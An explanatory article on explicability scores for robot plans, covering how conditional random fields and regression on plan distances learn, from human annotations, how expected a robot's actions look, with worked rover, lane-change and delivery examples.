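# Learning Explicability Scores from Human Judgments of Robot Plans

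## What is an explicability score, and why learn it from people?

An explicability score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how well a robot's plan matches what a human observer expects the robot to do. The idea comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs work out a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. These programs ordinarily look for the sequence that minimizes time, energy or some other quantity. People who watch a robot carry out that sequence may find it baffling, and a baffling robot can distract them, lose their trust or put them at risk. Since 2015 a small number of researchers, most of them at Arizona State University, have tried to measure the mismatch between plans and expectations and to make robots account for it when planning. To measure it, they have annotators judge plans or motions, and a learning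 algorithm extends those judgments to plans that nobody has judged.

In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, the 2017 conference paper that introduced the term, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a person who wants a robot to darken a room that is too bright. The robot can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights, or drive to the window and block the sun with its body. If driving to the window uses the least power, a planner that minimizes battery use will choose it. That plan achieves the goal, but hardly anyone in the room would have predicted it.

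### Two models of one robot

A planner works from a written description of the task. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book on this research, gives the usual form, which lists facts that can be true or false, a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can take it), effects (facts that it makes true or false) and a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state where the goal holds, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. The robot model is the robot's own description of its actions.

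The observer also has beliefs about what the robot can do and what resources its actions use. These beliefs are the human's model of the robot, and they may be wrong. In the bright room, the robot and observer agree on the goal and face the same window, but the observer does not know how much battery power each option takes. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) describes a self-driving car that changes lanes with sharp, calculated moves. These moves are the best choice given the car's sensing and steering, but they look reckless to a passenger who assumes it has ordinary human driving ability.

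An expected plan is one that the observer would predict from the human's model of the robot. The robot then looks for a plan that minimizes

cost(π) + α · dist(π, π′)

Here π is a plan the robot can carry out, π′ is the expected plan, dist measures how much the two differ, and α is a weight. Suppose, for example, that blocking the window uses 2 units of battery power and is at distance 1 from the expected plan, while adjusting the blinds uses 5 units and is at distance 0. The totals are 2 + α and 5, so the robot adjusts the blinds whenever α is above 3. In this example, α is the extra battery power a designer will accept to reduce the distance by one unit, and the formula does not determine its value.

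Kulkarni and colleagues explain that a robot can't always carry out the plan a person expects, because the human's model can contain plans that are impossible or extremely inefficient for the robot. The human's model can therefore guide the search for a plan, but it can't replace the robot's own model. In older work on "human-aware" planning, the robot models the person's goals and activities so that it can help or keep out of the way. Here the robot needs to estimate how its own behavior looks to a person.

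### Why the distance has to be learned

A designer who had a copy of the human's model would only have to choose a distance function, but that model is in the human's head. Zhang and colleagues call it inherently hidden and hard to glean, and add that it can differ arbitrarily from the robot's own. In the 2015 preprint of *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues add that the two models may not even share a representation.

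Zhang and colleagues give the example of a rover on a small grid. The robot model has actions such as driving from location 5 to location 4, or loading the box at location 4. An observer may think in terms of just three tasks, "collect", "store" and "observe", and may not care which box the rover is collecting. Two such descriptions can't be compared line by line, so Zhang and colleagues learn the output of the human's model instead of the model itself. They assume that people make sense of a plan by attaching tasks to its actions. They collect examples of these labels and train a conditional random field (a learned model that labels each action, taking its neighbors into account) to label new plans. They then use a simple function of the labels in place of the distance.

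Annotators have to look at the robot's plans because demonstrations by people would not provide the same information. A recording of a person darkening a room shows what that person would do, but Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues point out in *Plan Explicability for Robot Task Planning*, a short workshop paper, that the behavior people expect of a robot may or may not reflect how they would behave themselves.

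Robot motion is the easier case because people generally expect a robot to move in as straight a line as it can, so a designer can write that expectation down and measure the deviation from it. There is no such default for delivering parcels or stacking blocks.

A designer who knows the human's model may still not know which departures from the expected plan people mind. Kulkarni and colleagues faced this problem in settings such as driving and delivery, where norms are clear enough for a modeler to write the human's model by hand. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) reports no consensus on the distance function or on what should count as expected behavior. The difference in cost between two plans is one candidate for the distance function, but Sreedharan and colleagues observe that it assumes the designer knows the observer's cost function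 exactly and the observer cares only about cost. Kulkarni and colleagues instead fitted a regression from three plan distances to people's scores. In this literature, "learning the score" therefore covers two unknowns, what people expect and how much weight they give to departures from it.

### The fraction of explicable actions

Zhang and colleagues define a plan's explicability as any mapping from its sequence of action labels to a number between 0 and 1. The mapping they use, which Kulkarni and colleagues use too, is a plain fraction:

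score = (number of actions labeled explicable) / (number of actions in the plan)

In the task-label version, an action counts as explicable if the annotator could attach at least one task to it, and as inexplicable if the label is empty.

The rover example shows how an observer labels actions. The observer knows that the rover's goal is to fill a storage area and observe two marked locations. The rover starts at location 5, and the observer guesses that it will first collect the box at location 4. It drives to 4 and loads the box, so both actions get the label "collect". The storage area is close by, so the observer expects "store" next. The rover unexpectedly drives to location 1 instead, but it could be on its way to observe location 0, so the action gets the label "observe". The rover then drives back to 4. The observer sees no reason for this and leaves the label empty. Three of the four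 actions so far have a label, so the score is 3/4, or 0.75.

Each inexplicable action lowers the score of an N-action plan by 1/N, whatever the action is, so a 20-action plan with the same single oddity scores 19/20, or 0.95. In the 2015 preprint, the robot with the overly bright room could block the window or, worse, break the light bulbs. If breaking them takes one action out of 20, the plan still scores 0.95. A four-action plan with one pointless detour scores 0.75, which is lower than the 0.80 for a 20-action plan with four inexplicable actions. The score measures how much of a plan makes sense to an observer. It doesn't measure how bad the rest is, and comparisons between plans of very different lengths can mislead.

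The definition would also allow a mapping that gives some actions more weight, but later work has mostly kept the averaging. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) replaces the yes-or-no label with a probability that the action fits an expected plan, then takes the mean over all steps, so a single surprising step still lowers the score less in a longer plan.

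A planner could exploit the length effect by adding harmless, easily understood actions until an odd one hardly affects the score, especially when α is large and extra cost matters little. Zhang and colleagues raise this problem and reply that an action's label depends on its context, so a redundant action is unlikely to keep an explicable label when it serves no purpose at that point in the plan. A lane-change example from Kulkarni and colleagues supports the claim that context matters. Signaling left and then edging over is explicable, but edging over and then signaling is not, although the signal is the same action both times.

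The reply is plausible for an attentive human annotator. For a planner that consults a learned labeler, it holds only to the extent that the labeler has learned the same sensitivity to context. Zhang and colleagues offer the reply as an argument and do not test it on padded plans. It also doesn't address the effect of length itself. Even when a task requires a long plan and every action is necessary, one alarming step will barely change the score.

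### Four ways of asking

The studies put different questions to their annotators, and the answers do not carry the same information.

The most detailed question asks annotators to label each action with a task, as with the rover. It is based on the psychological claim that people interpret a series of movements as serving subgoals, such as picking up a cup. An action can in principle have several labels, but Zhang and colleagues found a single label more convenient for people. In their experiment with a physical block-stacking robot, annotators could either label an action "building tower" or leave it blank.

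That is close to the question Kulkarni and colleagues asked annotators directly. Annotators marked each action 1 if they found it explicable and 0 if they did not, and the researchers computed the plan's score from these marks.

The most direct way to measure explicability is to ask people to rate the whole plan. In the block-stacking test, Zhang and colleagues' participants labeled each plan and then rated how comprehensible it was overall, from 1 to 10. The researchers used these ratings to check the computed fraction, not to train the model. The ratings avoid the length effect, since a person can give a 20-action plan a 2 because of one broken bulb. However, a low rating does not show which action caused it.

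Continuous motion doesn't divide naturally into actions that people can label. In *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), which studies robots that learn by trial and error, Gong and Zhang showed annotators two short segments of motion and asked which was more expected. They used many such choices to fit a surrogate reward, a learned function that is high where the observer expects the robot to go. Each choice is easy to make, but it only ranks the two segments and doesn't show whether the annotator found both surprising or neither.

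### Judging as it happens and judging afterwards

The timing of the judgment also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the annotator labels each action after seeing only the plan up to that point. The rover's return to location 4 gets an empty label because nothing so far explains it. Kulkarni and colleagues had people watch a simulation of the plan and then record whether they found each action explicable. An annotator who knows how the rover's trip ends might see the point of the return, or might realize that the "observe" guess one step earlier was wrong.

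In *Explicability?*, a survey of the field's competing terms, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) note that the opening of a plan may look inexplicable and become explicable as more actions follow, or the reverse. They attribute this to people being imperfect planners, who may not see at once where a sequence is heading, and to people revising their idea of the robot as they watch it.

Hanni and Zhang built their method around the second cause. In their example, a robot fetches four valuables, A to D, from a burning building. The observer expects it to take the shortest route, which begins with D. But the robot is sensitive to heat and avoids long corridors near the fire, so it takes C first. The observer can then infer that it dislikes fire. After that, a detour that avoids the flames and reaches B before A seems natural, though the observer would not have predicted it at the start.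 The robot's optimal plan now seems puzzling, because it uses a short passage beside the fire to reach A. Hanni and Zhang conclude that treating the human's model as fixed may be adequate when people see the whole plan at once, but fails when they watch it unfold.

Labels from the two procedures are therefore not interchangeable. One set records surprise as it occurs, which is what matters to someone working next to the robot. The other records how a person understands the plan in hindsight, which seems closer to how a supervisor reviews a plan before approving it.

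### Expected, legible, predictable, preferred

Explicability is easily confused with several related terms, which Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish using the example of a robot that moves on a grid and cannot go backwards. Behavior is explicable when it matches the expectations of an observer who knows the goal. The observer expects the robot to go straight to the goal, but the robot has an arm sticking out that might hit a wall, so it may favor a roundabout path that looks senseless to the observer. Legibility applies when the observer does not know the goal. In the example, the robot has three possible destinations, and a legible path reveals the real one early.

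"Predictability" has two senses. In research on robot motion, it means moving toward a known goal in the way people find likely, which Kulkarni and colleagues regard as the same thing as explicability. In task planning, a plan is predictable if, once it is under way, few ways of finishing it remain. Zhang and colleagues use the word in this second sense and measure it by asking annotators which task they expect after the current one. An explicable plan can be unpredictable in this sense, because an observer may have several equally good routes in mind. If a bizarre first move leaves only one continuation, the plan is predictable from then on, but the observer can still find it strange.

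Chakraborti and colleagues use this distinction to criticize the task-label method. They argue that an observer can name the task an action serves without having expected the plan. For the rover's third action, the observer expected "store", saw something else, and found a reason for it, so the action counted as explicable. Four of the survey's five authors had also worked on the paper they were criticizing. The method can be partly defended using the definition in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020), which treats behavior as explicable when the observer can attribute it to some model they think the robot might have, so that nothing about it is surprising. Task labels fit that looser definition fairly well, but they fit the stricter one, closeness to a plan the observer would have predicted, much less well.

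Preference is harder to separate from expectation. A household robot that does not vacuum while an elderly person sleeps may be respecting a wish, or it may be doing what people expect of a sensibly designed robot. Chakraborti and colleagues think the distinction may make no difference to the planning algorithm, but it does matter for the data, because annotators asked about their expectations can easily answer with their preferences. They call the experiments of both Zhang and colleagues and Kulkarni and colleagues "noticeably susceptible" to this. The original example shows how close the two ideas are. In the 2015 preprint, using the blinds or the lights was "far more desirable" than breaking the bulbs. In the 2017 version, where the robot stands at the window, the same two options would "better match the human's expectation".

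Gong and Zhang explicitly asked annotators which motion they expected more, not which one they preferred. Their motivating case is a drone that cannot fly straight because of a heavy wind the observer does not know about. A smooth curve would be more efficient, but a zigzag that stays near the straight line is likely to look more expected. The wording helps, but it cannot guarantee that annotators answer the question as asked. An expected motion can also be unsafe, since an observer with a mistaken model of the robot can expect something dangerous. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) therefore treats safety as a separate requirement alongside explicability.

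## How does a sequence labeler learn which actions look expected?

Zhang and colleagues treat predicting annotators' labels as sequence labeling, a standard problem in language processing. A sequence labeler gives each item in a sequence one label, and neighboring labels can depend on each other. Sutton and McCallum's tutorial *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) gives the example of "New York", which is a location on its own but part of an organization's name in "New York Times". A program that classified each word separately would struggle with this. Robot actions raise the same difficulty, because a drive to location 4 can look sensible or pointless depending on what the robot was doing before.

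### Tasks, pairs of labels and the rover

The rover's three tasks are COLLECT, STORE and OBSERVE. In the general definition, an action label can be any subset of these tasks, so there are eight possible labels, including the empty set.

To measure predictability too, Zhang and colleagues ask annotators to give each action two labels. The current label is the task the action serves, and the next label is the task the annotator expects to follow. An empty next label means the annotator can't tell what comes next or thinks no tasks remain. Each label has eight options, so there are 64 possible pairs. If each label can hold at most one task, there are 16.

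In the example, the rover moves between nine locations. It can drive to an adjacent location, load a box, unload it or make an observation. Boxes are at locations 2 and 4, and a storage area is at location 3. Each plan starts with a null action, a0, so the annotator can record an expectation before the rover moves. The labels below are Zhang and colleagues' illustration of how a person might reason, and did not come from an experiment.

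| Action | Current label | Next label | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0: start at 5 | START | COLLECT | There is a box close by, at 4 |
| a1: drive from 5 to 4 | COLLECT | STORE | As expected; storage will be the nearest target afterwards |
| a2: load the box at 4 | COLLECT | STORE | As expected |
| a3: drive from 4 to 1 | OBSERVE | STORE | Unexpected, but the rover may be going to observe location 0 |
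| a4: drive from 1 to 4 | empty | empty | The rover is going back and forth for no apparent reason |

The explicability score ignores a0, so it is still 3/4 for this stretch of the plan. Predictability is stricter and counts an action only if it has a current task and its next label matches the task that follows, or if the annotator correctly expects no further task. Here only the forecast at a0 was correct. After a1 and a2, the annotator expected STORE, but the rover appeared to go to observe something. After a3, the annotator expected STORE again, but the next action had no task. Predictability includes the null action a0, so the score for the same stretch is 1/5.

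### What the labeler has to work with

For each action, the labeler receives the action's description and the facts that hold after the robot has taken it. For a1, these features are "navigate", rover at 4, one box at 2, the other box at 4, and storage area at 3. A program can compute them from the robot model, so nobody has to write them by hand for each plan. The annotator doesn't need to understand the features, as long as the features correlate with the annotator's labels.

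Facts about the state can matter even when the robot's movement is the same. Zhang and colleagues compare a robot driving along a path while holding a cup with one driving along the same path while holding a knife. The list of facts distinguishes the two cases, which a record of the motion alone would not.

The 2015 preprint proposed two further kinds of feature. Motion features would describe how the robot moves, including how smoothly. Zhang and colleagues note that people might interpret a robot's river crossing as swimming, pedaling or propelling, depending on how the motion looks. Interaction features would record how far the robot is from the person and what the person is doing. Interaction features are harder to use in planning because the robot has to score a plan before carrying it out, so it would need to predict where the person will be. The rover experiments in both versions of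 the paper use only the plan features, so the labeler has no information about speed, smoothness or distance from a person, any of which could make an ordinary action alarming.

### The linear-chain model

A linear-chain conditional random field links each label to the one before it and to the features. In its standard form, the probability of a whole sequence of labels y, given the plan's features x, is

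p(y | x) = (1 / Z(x)) · exp( Σₜ Σₖ θₖ fₖ(yₜ, yₜ₋₁, xₜ) )

The index t runs over the actions. Each fₖ is a feature function, usually a yes-or-no test with value 1 or 0. One function might equal 1 when the label is STORE and the rover is carrying a box, and another when the label is STORE and the previous label was COLLECT. Training assigns each function a weight θₖ. A positive weight makes label sequences that pass the test more probable, and a negative weight makes them less probable. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the exponential term over every possible label sequence for the plan, makes the probabilities add to 1.

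Zhang and colleagues give a joint distribution, p(x, y), but the standard form is conditional. The conditional form is simpler to use here because it describes how labels depend on a given plan without modeling how likely the plan is.

Zhang and colleagues mention the hidden Markov model as an alternative. Unlike a conditional random field, it models the inputs, and it assumes that each observation depends only on the label at that step. The facts in a planning state fit this assumption badly because they overlap and constrain each other. For example, a rover at location 4 is not at location 5, and a box in the rover's hold is no longer on the ground. A conditional random field can use all these facts without modeling how they relate. However, *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* also reports an argument that models which describe the inputs have an advantage on small data sets.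 Annotated plans are scarce in this research, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare the two models.

Scarce data is also a reason to keep the chain simple. *Educational Content Linking for Enhancing Learning Need Remediation in MOOCs* (2020), a thesis that applies the same kind of model to course materials, uses a linear chain partly because a simpler model is less likely to overfit when annotations are hard to get.

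### Training and decoding

Training starts from labeled plans and looks for the weights that make those labels most probable. The usual procedure compares how often each feature function equals 1 in the annotators' labels with how often the current weights predict it will, then raises or lowers that function's weight according to the difference. Training is finished when the two counts agree for every function. Programmers usually add a penalty on large weights so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns in a small data set. Zhang and colleagues do not describe their fitting procedure.

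To label a new plan, a program finds the most probable label sequence. With 16 possible label pairs for each action, a 20-action plan has 16²⁰ possible sequences, or about 10²⁴, which is too many to check one by one. Because the chain connects only adjacent labels, the program can work from left to right and keep, for each possible label of the current action, only the best sequence that ends with that label. That takes 16 × 16 comparisons per action, or about 5,000 for the whole plan. A similar left-to-right sum gives Z(x).

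Normalizing over whole sequences with Z(x) also avoids an error called label bias, as *Efficiently Inducing Features of Conditional Random Fields* (2012) notes. The error arises in some older models that normalize at every step, because they must divide a total probability of 1 among the possible next labels even when none of them suits the action.

### A three-action example

Suppose there are only two labels, E for expected and U for unexpected, and that training has produced these scores for a plan of three actions:

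| Action | Score for E | Score for U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each pair of equal adjacent labels adds 1. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as for a trained model. A program that labeled each action separately would pick the higher score in each row and get EUE, for an explicability score of 2/3.

The chain gives a different result. At action 2, the best sequence ending in E is EE, with a total of 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5, and the best ending in U is EU, with 2 + 1 = 3. At action 3, the best sequence ending in E is EEE, with 3.5 + 1 + 1 = 5.5, and the best ending in U is EUU, with 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5. EEE has the highest total, so the plan scores 1.0.

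| Sequence | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| EEE | 5.5 | 0.48 |
| EUU | 4.5 | 0.18 |
| EUE | 4.0 | 0.11 |
| EEU | 4.0 | 0.11 |
| UUU | 3.5 | 0.06 |
| UUE | 3.0 | 0.04 |
| UEE | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| UEU | 1.0 | 0.01 |

A chain can therefore smooth over a single odd action. The features of action 2 point to U, but labeling it U would lose the bonuses for matching its two neighbors, which outweigh that evidence. In this example, any bonus above 0.25 for equal neighboring labels is enough to prevent the U label. Smoothing is useful when the evidence about action 2 is just noise, but if the action really is strange, the planner receives a perfect score for a plan that contains it.

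The perfect score also doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty. EEE is the most probable sequence, but its probability is below one half, so under the same weights the plan is slightly more likely than not to contain at least one unexpected action. Zhang and colleagues compute the score by counting labels in the best sequence. Averaging the probability of E over the three actions would instead give a score of about 0.71.

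Smoothing can also spread surprise to neighboring actions. Suppose the evidence against action 2 grows and its U score rises from 1 to just above 2. The best sequence then changes from EEE to EUU, because once action 2 is U, giving action 3 the same label earns the bonus. The explicability score falls from 1.0 to 1/3, although the features of action 3 still favor E. It skips 2/3, the score that labeling each action separately would give.

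The amount of smoothing depends on the training data. If an annotator labels this plan EUE, the labeling has no equal adjacent pairs, while the current weights predict an average of 1.43, so training on that example would lower the bonus. If odd actions mostly come in runs, as they do when a robot spends several steps on an unexplained detour, training would raise the bonus and make isolated odd actions harder to detect.

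The annotator labels each action after seeing only the plan so far, but the program decodes the finished plan, so a later action can change an earlier label. If the U score of action 3 were 2 instead of 0.5, the best sequence would be EUU, and action 2 would become unexpected because of an action the annotator had not seen when labeling it. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this mismatch. A robot that had to estimate how surprised a person is at each moment could avoid it by decoding the plan so far after every action and keeping only the newest label.

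### The synthetic rover test

To test whether a chain can learn a labeling scheme at all, Zhang and colleagues built a larger rover problem on a 4 by 4 grid. Each problem has one to three boxes, one to three storage areas and one to three places to observe, all placed at random. The observer knows the public goal, which is to fill every storage area and make every observation. The rover also has hidden goals, extra locations it must visit for reasons the observer doesn't know. To meet both kinds of goal, the rover takes detours, which Zhang and colleagues call oscillations. Adding hidden goals widens the gap between the robot model and the human's model of the robot.

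A rule supplied the labels in this test, and no people took part. After each action, the rule compares the length of a plan for achieving the public goal from the new state with the length of one from the previous state. If the remaining plan has become shorter, the current label is the task of the nearest relevant target, such as STORE when the rover is loaded and a storage area is closest. The label is empty if the plan has not become shorter or if two targets tie. The next label is the task the rover would reach soonest after finishing the current one, and it is also empty in a tie.

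The rule is a reasonable first guess at human judgment, but the two sometimes differ. A rover halfway between two useful targets gets an empty label, although a person might think either destination made sense. The rule is also lenient on detours. If the rover drives three steps away from everything useful and three steps back, the outward steps get empty labels, but the return steps normally count as explicable because they shorten the remaining plan. The annotator in the small example, by contrast, objected to the step back.

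Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 samples with one to three hidden goals and tested it on 100 samples, raising the maximum number of hidden goals from one to six. They divided the score from the predicted labels by the score from the rule's labels. For both explicability and predictability, the ratios were generally between 50% and 150%, and the number of hidden goals made little difference. They conclude that the approach is effective whether the two models are similar or very different.

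A range of 50% to 150% of the true score is wide for a number between 0 and 1. A plan with a true score of 0.8 could get a predicted score anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0, and one with a true score of 0.6 could get anything from 0.3 to 0.9, so the labeler might rank the worse plan first. The range alone guarantees the correct order only when one true score is more than three times the other.

A labeler with errors of this size can still rank plans correctly. If it underestimated every plan's score by the same 30%, the order would not change. Ranking depends on how much the error varies between plans for the same goal, which the ratios do not show. The paper's tests of plan selection, in which the planner picks the candidate with the highest predicted score, give more direct evidence about ranking.

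A program could also predict scores within this range without learning anything. If it gave every plan a score of 2/3, its prediction would be between 50% and 150% of the true score for any plan whose true score was at least 0.45. If it called every action explicable, it would be in range for any plan whose true score was at least 2/3. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a baseline for the prediction test, or how many individual labels were right. A correct score doesn't guarantee correct labels, because if one action in a ten-action plan is inexplicable and the labeler flags a different one, the score is still 0.9.

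The result for larger numbers of hidden goals is encouraging but has the same weakness, because performance could have deteriorated a fair amount within a range this wide. Six hidden goals was also the maximum, so some of the hardest test problems may have had no more hidden goals than the training problems did.

### What a linear chain leaves out

Zhang and colleagues call the linear chain "very limited in capturing history information" but argue that state and action features together were sufficient for their domains. The small rover example shows where these features can fail. After a4 the rover is at location 4 with a box on board, exactly as it was after a2. The features for a4 are "navigate" and those facts. A second rover that starts at location 1 with the same box already loaded and drives to 4 on its way to the storage area at 3 would have identical features on arrival, but its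 move is sensible. Apart from the features, the chain can use only the neighboring labels to separate the two cases, and these don't show that the first rover was at location 4 two steps earlier.

The 2015 preprint attributes this to the model not directly representing correlations between observations in different states, such as driving back and forth. The choice of features is also partly responsible, though. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* explains that the feature functions in a linear chain may use observations from any time step, and only the links between labels are restricted to neighbors. A designer could keep the same model and add the feature "the rover was here two actions ago", but someone has to anticipate each pattern people find odd and write a feature for it.

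The synthetic test is a poor measure of how much missing history hurts a labeler, because the rule labels each action using only the states just before and just after it, so remembering anything earlier would not help. The errors in the test more likely occur because the rule is hard to match. It calls a planner at every step to measure the remaining work, while the chain adds up weights on simple facts. People may well need more history than the rule does, in which case the test understates the effect of missing history.

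### Attempts to go beyond the chain

Zhang and colleagues hoped to improve performance with more general conditional random fields and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM is a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier items. It learns from data what to keep in that summary, so designers don't have to list the relevant patterns in advance.

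The more general random field arrived in 2018. Gong and Zhang, in *Behavior Explanation as Intention Signaling in Human-Robot Teaming*, used a skip-chain model, which adds links between labels that are not adjacent. Their example is a person who asks a robot for coffee and expects it to go to the kitchen. It goes to a locker in the living room instead, which is puzzling until it comes back with the coffee maker. The person can then go back and give the first action a task. To represent this, the model multiplies the usual chain by an extra factor for each link between an inexplicable action and a later one:

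p(L | π) = (1 / Z) · Πₜ Ψₜ(lₜ, lₜ₋₁, π) · Π₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎ Ψᵤᵥ(lᵤ, lᵥ, π)

Here L is the sequence of labels l for the plan π, each Ψ is a positive number that is larger when the labels fit together better, and u and v are the positions of the two linked actions. The extra factors depend on the two labels and on how far apart the actions are, because people remember a limited amount of context. A plan in which a label changes becomes two training examples, one with the original label and one with the revised one. To limit computation, Gong and Zhang's implementation uses only the three actions after the puzzling one, so a coffee maker that appeared later would not help explain it.

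Gong and Zhang used the model to decide when the robot should announce what it is about to do, and what it should mention. A rule again produced the training labels, this time for a simulated household robot that makes coffee and cleans a bathroom. Two groups of 20 online participants judged 16 scenarios with an average of 1.75 deliberately random actions per plan. Participants flagged 3.03 actions per plan as questionable when the robot was silent and 2.48 when it announced its intentions. This is evidence that the announcements helped, but Gong and Zhang did not test whether skip links predict labels better than a plain chain.

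Zakershahrak and Zhang (2019) kept the original labeler, a conditional random field, in *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*. They trained it on 34 plan traces from people who said after each robot action whether it made sense. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues list recurrent networks and transformers (the neural networks behind current language models) as possible labelers, but the only completed work they cite for this method is the conditional random field of 2017. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a recurrent or transformer labeler trained on people's explicability labels. Prompting a general-purpose language model to guess an observer's reaction is a different method, because the model does not learn from labeled plans.

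*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a home robot that stores, for each action, the set of actions a user expects next. If the robot's next action is not in the set, the robot explains itself and adds the action to the set. The method is easy to personalize because the robot can keep separate sets for different users, but each judgment depends on just one previous action, which is even less history than the chain uses.

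The best support for the hope about LSTMs comes from a related problem, diagnosing why a robot's action failed. *What went wrong?* (2020) compared three ways of doing this using sensor data from a Baxter robot handling everyday objects. An LSTM classified 94% of cases correctly, more than either a hidden Markov model or a conditional random field. The paper attributes this to the LSTM's ability to learn from events far apart in a sequence. But unlike the physical causes of a failure, which leave traces in the sensor data, a person's surprise depends on beliefs that no sensor records.

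A network with many more weights would also need more labeled plans than these studies collected from people. Zakershahrak and Zhang had 34 traces, and the block-stacking experiment had 23 distinct plans. The synthetic rover problem has no such limit, because its rule can label as many plans as a computer can generate. Zhang and colleagues could easily have compared an LSTM with the chain there, although a fair test of memory would need a rule whose labels depend on more than the last step.

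## How does regression on plan distances learn a score for a whole plan?

Labeled plans are scarce, and the method of Kulkarni and colleagues reduces what must be learned from them. A designer writes down the human's model of the robot, and a planner uses it to work out which plans the person would predict. The labels are then needed only to learn how much people mind different kinds of departure from those plans. Kulkarni and colleagues described the method in a 2016 preprint and published a short summary at a conference in 2019.

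To score a robot's plan, a program first finds the expected plans, which Kulkarni and colleagues define as the optimal plans in the human's model. It picks the expected plan closest to the robot's plan and measures the distance between the two in actions, causal links and states. A regression function then predicts the score from these three distances. The function is fitted to sample plans scored by annotators, where each score is the fraction of the plan's actions marked explicable.

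Kulkarni and colleagues call the fitted function the "explicability distance". The name is confusing because the function predicts annotators' scores, so its value should be high, rather than low as a distance would be, when a plan is close to what people expect.

### Three distances between plans

Srivastava, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed distances of this kind in their 2007 paper *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans*. They wanted planners to return several plans for the same goal, and needed to measure how varied a set of plans was. Kulkarni and colleagues hypothesize that such distances also track how unexpected a plan looks to a person.

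Let π be the robot's plan and π′ the expected plan. The action distance compares the sets of distinct actions in the two plans, A(π) and A(π′):

δ_A = 1 − |A(π) ∩ A(π′)| / |A(π) ∪ A(π′)|

The fraction is the number of actions the two plans share divided by the number that appear in either. Two plans with the same actions are at distance 0, and two plans with no actions in common are at distance 1.

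A causal link joins two actions when one makes a fact true and the next one needs that fact as a precondition. For example, driving to a desk makes it possible to put a parcel down there. With Cl(π) as the set of links in a plan, the causal-link distance has the same form:

δ_C = 1 − |Cl(π) ∩ Cl(π′)| / |Cl(π) ∪ Cl(π′)|

The state-sequence distance compares the situations the two plans pass through, step by step. If the longer plan has n actions and the shorter has n′, then

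δ_S = (1/n) · [ Σₖ d(sₖ, s′ₖ) + (n − n′) ]

where the sum runs over the first n′ steps, and sₖ and s′ₖ are the sets of facts that hold after step k in each plan. The distance d between two states is 1 minus the number of facts they share divided by the number of facts in either. Each extra step in the longer plan has no counterpart, so it counts as a full mismatch of 1.

The square brackets in this formula keep the distance between 0 and 1. Sreedharan and colleagues include them in their book, but Kulkarni and colleagues' full paper omits them, so each extra action would add 1 to the distance, which could rise well above 1.

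### A late turn signal

In Kulkarni and colleagues' simulated car domain, changing lanes takes three consecutive squeeze actions, each moving the car part of the way across. One of their inexplicable plans is LeftSqueeze, LeftSqueeze, LeftSqueeze, LeftLightOn. The explicable version has the same four actions with LeftLightOn first.

Both plans have the same set of actions, {LeftSqueeze, LeftLightOn}, so the action distance is 1 − 2/2 = 0. It would still be 0 if the car squeezed ten times, because a set holds each action only once.

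For the state-sequence distance, suppose a state records only the car's position, from 0 in the old lane to 3 in the new one, and whether the signal is on. The distance excludes the starting state, which is the same in both plans.

| After action | Robot's plan | Expected plan | Distance between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | position 1, signal off | position 0, signal on | 1 |
| 2 | position 2, signal off | position 1, signal on | 1 |
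| 3 | position 3, signal off | position 2, signal on | 1 |
| 4 | position 3, signal on | position 3, signal on | 0 |

The distances add up to 3 over four steps, so δ_S is 3/4.

The causal-link distance depends on how the designer defines the actions. In both plans, each squeeze puts the car where the next squeeze begins, which gives two links. If the human's model also requires the signal to be on before the car squeezes, the expected plan has a third link, from LeftLightOn to LeftSqueeze. The robot's plan lacks that link because the signal comes on too late to enable anything, so δ_C is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. If the designer leaves out the requirement, both plans have the same two links and δ_C is 0. The action distance never reflects the order of the actions, and the causal-link distance reflects it only if the model contains the right precondition.

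The regression's three features for the late-signal plan are 0, 1/3 and 3/4. A driver who objects only to the late signal scores the plan 3/4, while a driver who also objects to squeezing without a signal scores it 0. Both scores would go into the training data with the same features, so the regression would have to predict a value between them.

The state-sequence distance also depends on how many facts the designer lists. Suppose each state includes eight more facts, such as the positions of other cars, that are the same in both plans at every step. The first three pairs of states now share 8 facts out of 12, so each pair is at distance 1/3 instead of 1. δ_S falls from 3/4 to 1/4, although the car's behavior hasn't changed. A designer who adds facts to the description would therefore need to refit the regression.

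### One trip or two

In Kulkarni and colleagues' other domain, a one-armed Fetch robot delivers parcels, electronic devices and drinks in an office, carrying them on a tray. The lowest-cost way to deliver a device and a cup is to take both at once, but the cup might tip over and spill onto the device. The designer gave this risky combination a higher cost in the human's model, so the expected plan is to make two trips.

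In a simplified version, the robot's plan has five actions: pick up the device, pick up the cup, drive to the desk, put down the device and put down the cup. The expected plan has seven, because the robot delivers the device, drives back for the cup and then delivers the cup. The drive back is the only distinct action missing from the robot's plan, so the action distance is only 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17, even though making separate trips keeps the device dry.

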